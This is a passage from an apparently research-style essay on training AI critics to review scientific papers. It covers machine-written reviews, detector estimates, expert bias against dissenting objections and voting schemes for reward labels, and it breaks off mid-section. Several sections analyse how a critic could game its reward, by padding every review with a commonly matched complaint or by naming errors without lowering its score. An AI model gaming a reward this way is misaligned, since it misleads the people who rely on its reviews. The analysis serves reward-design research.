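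Reviews by language models can also look well argued without raising the most important problems. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) compared human and AI reviews of ICLR 2025 papers. The AI reviews more often had an explicit argument structure and connected several parts of a paper, while human reviewers more often raised larger weaknesses, such as problems with a paper's framing or contribution. Prompting the model to review like an expert narrowed some differences but mostly strengthened its existing tendencies. A reward for explicit reasoning might also strengthen those tendencies.

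### Machine-written reviews in the record

So far, the reward has come from human reviewers or from models acting as judges. Review records now mix the two, because many reviewers use language models to write their reviews. In an early study, *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) compared the overall mix of words in reviews with that in known human and AI texts. They estimated that language models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024.

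ICLR allowed reviewers for its 2026 conference to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, estimated that models had fully written 15,899 of the reviews and helped with more than half. Pangram sells the detector that produced these figures. To check the detector, Emi ran it on reviews from 2022, and it labelled none as fully AI-generated.

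Old reviews are an easy test, however, because nobody had polished them with a language model. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that Pangram labels about 3% of polished human reviews as fully AI-generated. Even if 60% of ICLR 2026 reviews were polished human reviews, this mislabelling would account for only about two of the 21 percentage points.

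Other detectors give very different figures. *Sem-Detect* (2026) introduces one that looks at a review's meaning as well as its wording. On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, it labelled 5% as fully AI-generated and 61% as human reviews refined by AI, while Pangram's detector gave 24% and 32%. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used two more, MELD and GigaCheck:

| Detector | Flagged at ICLR 2026 | Flagged at ICLR 2027 | Human reviews flagged, before 2023 | Polished human reviews flagged | AI-written reviews flagged |
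|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | 44.6% | 62.7% | 0.1% | 39.5% | 100% |
| GigaCheck | 16.5% | 16.8% | 0.1% | 7.7% | 66–99%, depending on the model |

(Gusev set both detectors to flag one in a thousand of the older reviews.)

MELD's higher figures probably include many reviews that were polished rather than fully machine-written. Results from Pangram and GigaCheck suggest that about a fifth of ICLR 2026 reviews, or slightly fewer, were fully machine-written, but the *Sem-Detect* result means the share could be much lower. By 2027 the share may have grown a great deal, as MELD's results suggest, or hardly at all, as GigaCheck's suggest.

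### Reviewers repeating one another

Gusev also measured whether reviewers of the same paper made the same criticisms. GPT-6 Luna listed the problems raised in each review and grouped those that were the same. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the shorter list.

At ICLR, this overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviews stayed about the same length, with just over seven criticisms each, but a third review added only 5.46 new criticisms in 2027, down from 6.12 in 2026. Across both years, two reviews that MELD flagged overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording explains little of this difference, since overlap rose by less than one percentage point when a model rewrote pairs of human reviews.

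Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev speculates that some reviewers may have reworded criticisms from a language model. ICLR also changed its review form from asking for "weaknesses" in 2026 to "critical weaknesses" in 2027, which could have led reviewers to concentrate on the same main problems. The measurement is somewhat uncertain because Gusev checked the grouping of criticisms only against other language models.

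If reviewers consult the same few models, some of their individual errors become shared bias, which averaging cannot remove. A developer might still think the labels are more reliable, because more repetition would look like better agreement between reviewers.

Training can then amplify the repetition. Suppose that 10% of human reviews and 40% of machine-written ones complain about missing baselines. If a fifth of all reviews are machine-written, the complaint appears in 16% of them. A critic that imitated these reviews would make the complaint at about the same rate, but a reward for matching them can push the rate much higher.

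Take the earlier reward for shared criticisms, $2S/N$, where $S$ is the number shared and $N$ is the total in both reviews. Adding a criticism that has a probability $p$ of matching the reference raises the expected reward if

$$\frac{2S+2p}{N+1} > \frac{2S}{N}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{S}{N}$$

Adding the complaint raises a critic's reward only if the chance of a match is more than half the current reward. For a critic that usually scores 0.30, that threshold is 15%. If the record contained only human reviews, the complaint would match 10% of the time and would not be worth adding. At 16%, a critic that cannot predict which reviewers will make the complaint gains by adding it to every review. If reviewers then use that critic, the next year's record will contain the complaint even more often.

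### What filtering would cost

A developer could try to break this loop by leaving out recent reviews or those that a detector flags. Gusev's sample of 299,168 ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2027 gives an idea of the cost:

| Filter | Reviews left | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only ICLR 2020–2023, reviewed before ChatGPT | 41,021 (14%) | No reviews of recent research |
| Remove reviews flagged by MELD | about 179,000 (60%) | Loses many human reviews that a model only polished |
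| Remove reviews flagged by GigaCheck | about 259,000 (86%) | Keeps some reviews that models wrote |

Filtering by date probably leaves enough reviews for training. The older reviews cover 11,127 papers, more than twice as many as ProReviewer's developers used. But a critic trained only on older reviews would learn nothing from reviewers about newer methods, and it would still learn the mistakes in those reviews.

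Using detectors keeps more of the recent data, but they cannot catch a reviewer who rewrites a model's criticisms by hand. Removing polished reviews may also disproportionately exclude reviewers whose first language is not English. Even a very accurate detector can make mistakes. *Gen-Review* (2025) found that one detector, Binoculars, wrongly flagged six ICLR reviews from 2019–2022.

Older reviews are less suitable for testing, because the critic's pretraining data may include them and the decisions. Recent papers avoid this problem, but their reviews are the most likely to contain machine-written text. A developer could instead train on older records and pay a small panel to grade the critic's objections to new papers, provided the panellists do not use a language model to do the grading.

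## Do expert reviewers reject sound but unconventional work?

A panel that grades objections without help from a language model still brings its field's views to the task. If most specialists resist unconventional work, their grades will contain a shared bias. Research on this resistance tends to mix three things:

- *dislike of novelty*, when reviewers mark work down because it is unlike anything before it;
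- *preference for one's own school*, when they favour results or authors on their own side of a dispute;
- *rejection of a correct objection*, when they dismiss a true criticism, for example because it conflicts with normal practice in their field.

An AI critic could learn from reviewers to reject novel work, work from other schools of thought, and correct objections. Learning to reject correct objections matters most, because objections are what a critic produces, but nearly all the evidence is about the other two.

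### Novel proposals and novel papers

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school, which received 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

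A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs, so a proposal with 22 new pairs would have a novelty of one third.

The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel (standard error 0.64), a gap of about one standard deviation of all the scores. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

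Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators scored novel proposals lower than others but didn't disagree more about them. If novelty only made proposals harder to judge, disagreement should have increased, with some scores too high and others too low. The lower scores could reflect a shared bias, but the novel proposals may also have been worse. The researchers could not rule this out because they could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. The estimate also uses only the 689 evaluations for which they had enough information about the applicant.

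Journals seem to treat novelty differently. In 2022, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied submissions to 49 journals in biology and physics, and measured each manuscript's novelty by how unusual its combinations of cited journals were. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted.

These results can both be right, because reviewers of a finished paper can see whether the idea worked, while evaluators of a proposal have to predict whether it will. Authors may also not submit their most unconventional work to leading journals. Since critics mostly read finished papers, the journal study is probably the better guide to what they would learn about novelty.

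However, neither measure would detect most dissent. A paper arguing that education researchers analyse their trials incorrectly could have ordinary keywords and cite the usual journals, and so would count as conventional.

### Results that suit the reviewer

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested whether reviewers judge a method by its results. He invited 75 reviewers from a behaviourist psychology journal to assess a short manuscript about an invented experiment, and 67 did so. The experiment examined whether children lose interest in an activity once adults stop rewarding them for it, as critics of behaviourism claimed and most behaviourists denied.

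Every reviewer read the same introduction and methods. Two groups saw the same data, but Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves so that the results supported the behaviourist view for one group and contradicted it for the other. A third group saw no results. The last two groups saw ambiguous results, with a discussion that favoured a different side for each group.

The manuscript also contained an accidental error. It said that the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible.

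| What the reviewers saw | Rating of the methods (0–6) | Recommendation (0–6) | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results supporting behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results against it | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Reviewers rated the same methods 1.8 points lower when the results went against behaviourism and were almost three times as likely to notice the error. Some extra suspicion is reasonable, because a result that contradicts a well-supported theory is more likely to come from a mistake. That could justify looking harder for errors, but it doesn't justify rating the methods lower when the written procedure is the same.

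Reviewers who disliked the results had a real error to find, so they did not need to invent one. If this pattern holds generally, review records will contain fewer true criticisms of papers that confirm a field's beliefs, and a critic trained on those records will be less likely to challenge such papers.

The study was small. The percentages imply that 3 of 12 reviewers noticed the error in one group and 10 of 14 in the other, a difference that only just reaches statistical significance. The groups with mixed results don't fit the pattern, since reviewers noticed the error less often when the discussion was unfavourable. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they worked for instead of asking them.

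A larger experiment found a similar effect in medicine. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by EASE, an association of science editors, describes how 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each read one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the treatment had an effect. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend publication, gave the methods higher scores and found fewer errors.

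These reviewers may have found a positive result more interesting, whatever they believed about the treatment. Mahoney's two clear-cut results were equally decisive, so his experiment is a better test of whether reviewers favor their own school. The general preference for positive results may also be weaker than the older studies suggest. Discover Magazine's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a more recent experiment that found a preference, but not a huge one.

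### Reviewers close to the work

Another way to look for schools of thought is to compare reviewers who are close to a paper's authors with reviewers who are not. In 2018, Teplitskiy and colleagues did this with neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that asks reviewers to judge whether a study is valid and to ignore its importance. Reviewers gave higher scores to authors who were closer to them in the co-authorship network. Even distant reviewers gave higher scores than very distant ones, though neither group had much reason to do the authors a favour. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that researchers in different networks disagree about what counts as good science.

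Boudreau and colleagues found that the evaluators whose own publications were closest in topic to a proposal scored it about 0.9 points lower than the most distant evaluators did (standard error 0.33). The researchers assigned proposals to evaluators at random, so closeness itself probably caused the difference. They suggest that specialists notice more of a proposal's problems.

The conflict may arise because researchers can share a topic but belong to different schools. Behaviourists and their opponents both studied rewards, so their papers would have shared many keywords. The evaluators in the grant competition also didn't know whose proposals they were reading.

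In a 2017 study of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health, Li found that evaluators favoured applications in their own area but were also better informed about the quality of those applications. Excluding these evaluators from a panel would remove some useful knowledge along with some bias.

The choice of panel members can greatly change how proposals rank. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals using only scores from the evaluators whose expertise was closest to each proposal, the average proposal moved by 32 places.

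### What famous rejections can prove

Discoveries that journals first turned down can't show how well reviewers judge unconventional work, because nobody remembers the rejected papers that were wrong. People who think peer review is too conservative often cite these discoveries, which show only that reviewers make mistakes.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 unconventional papers are right. Careful reviewers reject 50 of the right papers and 99% of the wrong ones. Reviewers who toss a coin also reject 50 of the right papers, but only half of the wrong ones. Historians would find 50 rejected discoveries in both cases. But about a third of the papers the careful reviewers accept are right, compared with 1% for the coin-tossers.

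In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) traced 1,008 submissions to three elite medical journals, which accepted 62. Other journals later published 757 of the 946 rejected papers. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* reports that the accepted papers received more citations on average, but that the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers.

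The three journals had accepted none of the 14 most cited papers, but they had accepted fewer than 8% of the 819 papers that eventually appeared. If the 14 had been chosen at random, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that none was an accepted paper. The result therefore shows that the journals were poor at finding exceptional papers, but it doesn't show that they were biased against them.

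Editors rejected 12 of the 14 papers without sending them out for review, so expert reviewers had a chance to judge only two. The other 12 have no reviews that could be used to train a critic.

In larger samples, rejected papers usually receive relatively few citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compares rejected papers with others in the journals that eventually published them, which partly controls for the attention a prestigious journal brings. For 93% of the rejecting journals, the rejected papers received fewer citations than the median paper in their new journal. On average, they received about 40% as many. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that papers rejected by one social simulation journal and published in others averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for the papers it accepted.

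Machine learning conferences also reject a few papers that become influential. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, found later published versions of 2,365 out of 10,253 rejected papers. The 100 most cited averaged 214 citations each, and the next 100 averaged only 47. Reviewers had hardly distinguished the most influential papers from the others. The top 100 had an average score of 5.32, compared with 5.06 for the papers ranked 901st to 1,000th, which averaged about six citations. (Rasool and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.49 between scores and citations among these 1,000 papers, which is hard to reconcile with such similar averages.)

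Rasool and colleagues also trained a critic using later citations as the reward. It gave a score of at least 7 to 10.2% of the highly cited rejected papers, compared with 1.8% for human reviewers. However, the critic's scores for the 1,000 papers were almost a point higher on average than the reviewers', so some of the difference may come from leniency.

Some unconventional work may also never reach a reviewer. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened to areas of the life sciences after a leading scientist died early. The scientist's collaborators published less in the area, while other researchers published more (8.6% more on average in the working paper). The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

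Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person is alive. Hostile reviewers could explain this, but so could a lack of funding or contacts, and the study did not cover review decisions. If outsiders stay away, review records will contain neither their papers nor the objections they would have raised as reviewers.

### Do experts reject correct objections?

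None of these studies showed experts a correct objection and recorded whether they accepted it. Mahoney's study comes closest because its manuscript contained an error, but it shows which flaws reviewers raise themselves rather than how they respond to flaws that others raise. A direct test is hard to run because someone has to establish that the objection is correct without relying on the field's opinion.

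The scientists who graded criticisms for Kim and colleagues made 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI critics. In 54 of these, they complained that a critic had ignored the norms of the field, and in another 46, that it was too harsh or asked for something outside the paper's scope. Kim and colleagues say that the AI critics' points in these cases were usually technically correct by general scientific standards, but that the critics had misjudged how much the problems mattered.

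A correct dissenting objection could be lost here. The physicist who dismissed GPT-5.2's request for more detail about a CERN experiment may have been right that the detail didn't need to be published. But a reading researcher could dismiss item 2 in the reading-app review on similar grounds, saying that everyone in the field analyses pupils individually. The study treats the scientist's judgment as the correct answer, so it cannot show how many of these norms were sound.

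Some evidence also suggests that experts are open to such objections. In 45 comments, scientists praised the AI critics for their statistical and methodological rigour. Kim and colleagues say that the critics caught problems human reviewers often miss, including observations that researchers had wrongly treated as independent. Item 2 in the reading-app review describes the same kind of mistake.

The scientists also accepted most of the AI criticisms that no human reviewer had made, although they rated them as slightly less important. They gave the highest rating to 58% of the correct ones, compared with 64% of the correct criticisms that a human had also made. Experts evidently don't reject a point just because their colleagues missed it. They may still reject a point that their colleagues would dispute, and nobody has measured how often they reject correct points for that reason.

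### Do AI critics widen the range of criticism?

A critic that raises points humans miss could make reviewing less conservative, as long as it doesn't replace the variety among human reviewers. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviews of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21% of pairs when both reviews came from AI critics, compared with only 3% when both came from humans.

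Part of the gap between AI and human critics comes from review length. Suppose two reviewers share a quarter of their criticisms. If each makes four, one of the 16 possible pairs matches, or 6%. If each makes eight, two of 64 match, or 3%. The AI critics made 4.2 criticisms per review and the humans 8.8, so length alone would make the AI critics' match rate about twice the humans'. After adjusting for length, AI critics still repeated one another about three times as much as humans did.

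Adding one AI critic to a group of human reviewers would therefore broaden the criticism, but adding several brings diminishing returns:

| Reviewer or reviewers | Share of one human reviewer's criticisms that they also make |
|---|---|
| Another human | 26% |
| One AI critic | 27% |
| Three AI critics | 46% |

If the three critics had each found a random 27% of the human criticisms, together they would have found about 61%. Some of the shortfall may be because certain criticisms are hard for any AI critic to find, but the critics also repeated one another. Scientists complained about this repetition in 28 comments.

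The three models came from different companies, so using several suppliers does not guarantee varied opinions. Replacing a whole human panel with AI critics would probably narrow the range of criticism, even though about a quarter of AI criticisms match nothing in the human reviews. Experts accepted most of these unmatched criticisms, so they were mainly points the human reviewers had overlooked rather than ones the field would reject, which makes them weak evidence of independent thinking.

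### Prestige bias in AI reviewers

AI reviewers can also favour established researchers when they know who wrote a paper. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prestige over merit* with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. They took ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, and attached invented author names and real universities. They used two prestigious universities, Harvard and Stanford, and two less well-known public universities in the same states. The model acted as an editor or a reviewer and gave 402,500 responses.

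Papers attributed to the less prestigious universities received quality scores about 1.0% lower when the model acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer. As reviewer, it recommended rejection in 7.2% of cases instead of 6.7%, but the evidence for this difference is weak. The penalties are small, but *PNAS* had published these papers, and prestige could matter more for a borderline paper, where a small change in score can reverse the decision.

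The study used one model and no human reviewers, so it cannot show whether AI is more biased than people. Howell and colleagues cite two other audits that also found a preference for elite institutions. One tested nine language models on machine learning papers, and the other covered more than a thousand economics papers.

Hiding authors' names, as conferences such as NeurIPS already do for human reviewers, may not be enough to stop a language model from favouring famous authors. Before the experiment, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers without being told, probably because its training data included preprints or news coverage. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the papers. A model would not recognise a new paper by an unknown outsider, so one that favours famous authors could still put the outsider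 at a disadvantage.

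## When would an expert reward punish a correct dissenting objection, and what could prevent it?

How much a reward harms correct dissent depends on how likely each expert is to recognise a correct objection and on how the developer combines the experts' answers. The arithmetic of voting panels dates back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

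### What a larger panel does

Suppose that an objection is right and that each expert recognises this with probability $p$. A majority of three gets it right if all three recognise it or exactly two do, which happens with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.6$ this is 0.648. The same kind of sum gives the figures for nine experts:

| Chance that one expert recognises the objection | Majority of one | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
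|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 27% |

Adding independent experts makes a majority vote more accurate if each expert is more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate if each is more likely to be wrong. With 101 experts, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each expert has a 60% chance of being right, and about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

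The theorem assumes that the experts vote independently, meaning that once we know the objection is right, learning one expert's vote doesn't help us predict another's. If eight panellists follow the ninth, the nine votes provide no more evidence than one.

Some objections are also harder to recognise than others, and an overall accuracy figure can hide this. Suppose 100 correct objections consist of 80 ordinary ones, which each expert recognises with probability 0.7, and 20 dissenting ones, which each expert recognises with probability 0.2. The average probability is 0.6, as in the first row above.

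| Size of panel | Ordinary objections accepted (of 80) | Dissenting objections accepted (of 20) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0 | 4.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 62.7 | 2.1 | 64.8 |
| 9 | 72.1 | 0.4 | 72.5 |

The totals nearly match those in the simple case. A developer who checked only the totals would conclude that nine experts are better than one, which is true overall. But the larger panel removes the chance errors that let a few dissenting objections through, so the experts' shared bias decides nearly every case.

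Cortes and Lawrence point out that unusual papers get some protection at a conference because reviewers' errors vary. A critic in training gets less of this protection, because it learns from the average of thousands of labels, while a paper needs only one committee that happens to favor it. If one expert in five accepts a certain kind of objection, the critic earns on average a fifth of the reward it would get for an objection that every expert accepts, so it will learn to raise other objections instead.

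A developer can at least avoid making this worse by basing the reward on the share of experts who accept an objection rather than on the majority's verdict. In the example, the expected reward for a dissenting objection then stays at 0.2 at any panel size, whereas with majority labels it falls to 0.02 for a panel of nine.

### Where a dissenting objection loses reward

Item 2 in the reading-app review is the objection that the study should have treated schools as the units. Suppose this objection is correct but most reading researchers reject it.

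Rewarding a critic for matching reviewers' scores punishes a correct dissenting objection indirectly, because a critic that lowers its score for the error moves away from the reviewers' average. The critic could keep the objection in its review and still give the score it expects from them, so it might learn to mention serious errors without lowering its score for them.

A reward for matching reference criticisms gives item 2 no credit if no reviewer raised it, and may count it as wrong. Majority labels from a panel directly train a reward model to score objections like item 2 as incorrect.

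PaperCritic's reward leaves more room for dissent, because a criticism can raise precision without matching the reference list. Suppose the list has four criticisms and item 2 is not among them. The critic makes four points, two of which are on the list and count as sound and substantive. The other two are not on the list and do not count as sound and substantive. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so the reward is 0.50.

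Now the critic adds item 2. Recall stays the same. If the reward models accept the objection as sound and substantive, precision rises to 3/5 and the reward to 0.545. If they reject it, precision falls to 2/5 and the reward to 0.444. Adding the objection pays on average if the chance of acceptance is above

$$\frac{0.500-0.444}{0.545-0.444} \approx 0.55$$

No reviewer needs to have thought of the objection, but the reward models need to accept it somewhat more often than not.

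Whether the experts would accept the objection depends largely on how "sound" is defined. Under the definition Ryu and colleagues use, knowledge in the field can count against an objection, and an uncertain criticism gets no more credit than a false one. If the grader thinks specialists disagree about item 2, the critic loses as much reward as if it had misread the paper.

Item 2 still has a fair chance. Statistics textbooks explain why pupils in the same school are not independent, and a language model has probably been trained on those textbooks, even if most reading researchers have not read them. An objection that no field has yet accepted would have a lower chance. The dataset also leaves out criticisms that cite other work, which removes one of the main ways to support an unfamiliar point.

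PaperCritic's criticisms became more tentative during training, which may help some dissenting objections avoid punishment. The phrase "but it is unclear that" appeared in 0.3% of its criticisms after supervised fine-tuning and in 42% after reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 marked criticisms with this phrase as sound 11 percentage points more often than those without it. A grader who would reject "the analysis is wrong" might accept "it is unclear that pupils in the same school are independent", although authors can also dismiss the softer version more easily.

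### Most dissenting objections are probably wrong

A developer may have good reason to side with the experts. When most of them reject an objection, they are probably right much more often than not, and a critic rewarded for contradicting them would raise many false alarms.

Suppose that most experts reject 100 objections, of which 10 are correct. (The true share is hard to find out, because a panel's grades cannot reveal how often the panel itself is wrong.) The table shows what happens under four rules:

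| Rule | Correct objections accepted (of 10) | Wrong objections accepted (of 90) | Share of accepted objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 0 | 0 | – |
| Accept every dissenting objection | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Use a separate check that is right 80% of the time | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Use a separate check that is right 95% of the time | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |

Suppose 10 out of 100 objections are correct. A check that is right 80% of the time, on correct and wrong objections alike, would accept 8 correct objections and 18 wrong ones, so more than two-thirds of the objections it accepts would be wrong. If it still accepts 8 of the correct objections, it must reject at least 91% of the wrong ones for half of those it accepts to be correct.

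Even a perfectly accurate grader would discourage much of this dissent. A critic that couldn't tell good objections from bad and made all 100 would be right 10% of the time. PaperCritic's criticisms pass its tests 47% of the time, so adding these objections would rightly lower its reward. A bonus for disagreeing with experts would therefore mostly reward incorrect objections. A better remedy would distinguish correct from incorrect dissent, which would make the bonus unnecessary.

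The harm from false alarms also depends on who has to read them. Reviewing the 26 objections that pass the 80% check would take about four hours at the pace of the 45 scientists who graded criticisms for Kim and colleagues. That is about half an hour for each correct objection. An author might gladly spend that time before submitting a paper, but an area chair handling a dozen papers probably would not.

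### Choosing whose judgments count

Majority labels don't record who disagreed. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) keeps this information by training a model to predict how each annotator would label a new item. A developer then describes a jury, such as six statisticians and six reading researchers. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their answers and repeats the draw many times to find a typical result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

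The choice of jury can greatly change how much support an objection gets. Suppose that 90% of statisticians but only 10% of reading researchers accept item 2. If the panel has nine reading researchers for every statistician, 18% of its members accept it. A jury with equal numbers of each would give 50%, and a jury of only statisticians would give 90%.

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on toxic online comments. They asked 18 online community moderators to compose juries, and the moderators gave non-White annotators 2.9 times as many seats as they implicitly have in a large existing dataset. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody.

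The test did not involve research critics, whose task differs in an important way. People can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is offensive, so it makes sense to ask whose views should count. But an objection to a statistical analysis is right or wrong whoever is on the jury. To choose a good jury for item 2, the developer would already need to know that statisticians can judge it better than reading researchers can. That is easy to see here, but the better judges may be much harder to identify when two schools within one speciality disagree. A jury drawn from the annotators also won't accept an objection that none of them would accept.

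Another obstacle is that jury learning needs many labels from each identified annotator, and public review records usually don't show who wrote what. Expert panels do identify their members, but the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues made only about 86 gradings each, mostly on different papers. It is unclear whether that would be enough to predict a particular scientist's verdict on a new objection.

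### Comparing votes with predictions

Another method tries to identify when a minority knows something the majority does not. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people voted against it.

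Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree, although the capital is Harrisburg. Those who know this expect to be outnumbered. The average predicted vote for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, so "no" wins.

The method could work in the same way for item 2. Suppose that 30% of experts accept an objection of this kind when it is right and 5% when it is wrong, and that 30% of such objections are right. Suppose also that the experts know these figures but not whether this particular objection is right. An expert who finds the objection convincing will conclude that it is right with probability

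$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.05} = 0.72$$

and will predict that $0.72 \times 30\% + 0.28 \times 5\% = 23\%$ of colleagues accept it. The same calculation for an expert who rejects the objection gives a probability of 0.24 and a prediction of 11%.

Most experts vote against the objection whether it is right or wrong. If it is right, 30% accept it, which is more than the average prediction of $0.3 \times 23\% + 0.7 \times 11\%$, or about 15%, so the objection is surprisingly popular and wins. If it is wrong, only 5% accept it, which is less than the average prediction of about 12%, so it loses.

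Small panels are less reliable because one or two votes can change the result. For 100 such objections, the method would be expected to give these results:

| Rule | Correct objections accepted (of 30) | Wrong objections accepted (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Surprisingly popular answer, three experts | 19.7 | 10.0 |
| Majority of nine | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Surprisingly popular answer, nine experts | 24.1 | 5.0 |

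Increasing the panel from three experts to nine makes majority voting worse at recognising correct dissent but the surprisingly popular rule better. With nine experts, more than four-fifths of the objections that the rule accepts are correct, which would largely resolve the concern about false alarms. But these results assume ideal experts who know how opinion usually divides and reason perfectly about it.

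Prelec and colleagues tested their rule on people's answers to 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and the rule had little chance to overturn the majority.

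The art prices are the closest parallel to dissenting objections, because both professionals and laypeople were too reluctant to call a work expensive. For a work worth \$100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above \$30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. This is the same effect as in the jury arithmetic, but with real experts. The surprisingly popular rule effectively lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

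On the questions for which people gave their confidence, the surprisingly popular rule made 24.2% fewer errors than weighting votes by confidence, a more familiar way to help an informed minority. People who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who were right.

The rule works only if at least some panellists have the relevant evidence, as Prelec and colleagues acknowledge. A mistaken belief can also win if more experts hold it than their colleagues expect. If 15% of a field quietly holds a false theory and everyone expects the figure to be 5%, the false theory is surprisingly popular. Panellists could cheat by predicting little support for the answer they favour, although Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring scheme that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

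Prelec and colleagues suggest panel decisions about scientific merit as one use for the method. *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (2023) adapts it to the scores that reviewers give papers. Reviewers also predict one another's scores, and these predictions help correct for features, such as a famous author or a long proof, that can impress reviewers without showing that the paper is good. Training a critic this way would require predictions about individual objections. Making them should take a panel little extra time, since the experts have already read the paper and thought about the objection.

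### Asking for a refutation

Instead of taking a vote, a panel could also require any expert who rejects an objection to show why it is wrong, with a passage from the paper, a calculation or other data. The critic would then lose reward only for objections that someone had refuted.

This would separate objections that experts reject because they can refute them from objections they reject because of custom, which a vote counts the same way. Anyone can refute item 3 in the reading-app review by pointing to the appendix. Answering item 2 with "everyone in our field analyses pupils individually" doesn't refute it, because that only describes a custom. Data showing that pupils' gains hardly differ from school to school would refute it.

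The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study dismissed an objection from a critic that misread the air-pollution paper and another from a critic that asked for details of the CERN experiment. Under this rule, only the first critic would lose reward.

Some false objections are easy to refute. PaperCritic flagged an equation in a reinforcement learning paper as inconsistent and proposed a correction identical to the original. Its criticisms about inconsistent notation were rated sound 25 percentage points less often than its other criticisms, so simply comparing them with the paper's text might remove many of its errors without removing its dissenting objections.

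The main danger is that a critic could escape refutation by making vague complaints, such as a request for another baseline. A developer could require each objection to state what evidence would answer it, and reward unrefuted objections less than confirmed ones. Experts would also need more time to try to refute an objection than to vote on it. Without that time, some wrong objections would survive only because nobody had tried to refute them.

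Authors' replies are the nearest thing to such refutations in existing training data, but authors have an interest in the outcome. PaperCritic's soundness model is a more neutral version. It was trained to reconstruct a criticism's premises and write an explanation of whether they are true, and the critic receives no credit until this is done. The explanation can still rest on what the field believes, so a developer who wanted to protect dissent would have to require evidence from the paper, data or a calculation.

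### Fitting critics to individual researchers

Developers could train several critics, each on one researcher's judgments, to preserve disagreements that averaging would remove. If only one expert in ten accepts item 2, the critic trained on that expert's judgments would keep raising it.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this for research ideas in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*. Their participants, mainly quantum researchers, compared pairs of proposals. The system rates each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, importance and depth. It starts with the weights the community seems to give these criteria, then adjusts them for each researcher and adds rules for preferences that depend on context. With 15 comparisons per researcher, it could predict that different people would make opposite choices between the same two proposals.

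In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, as did three language models. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings. They then tested how often each reward model put two ideas in the order that a given researcher preferred:

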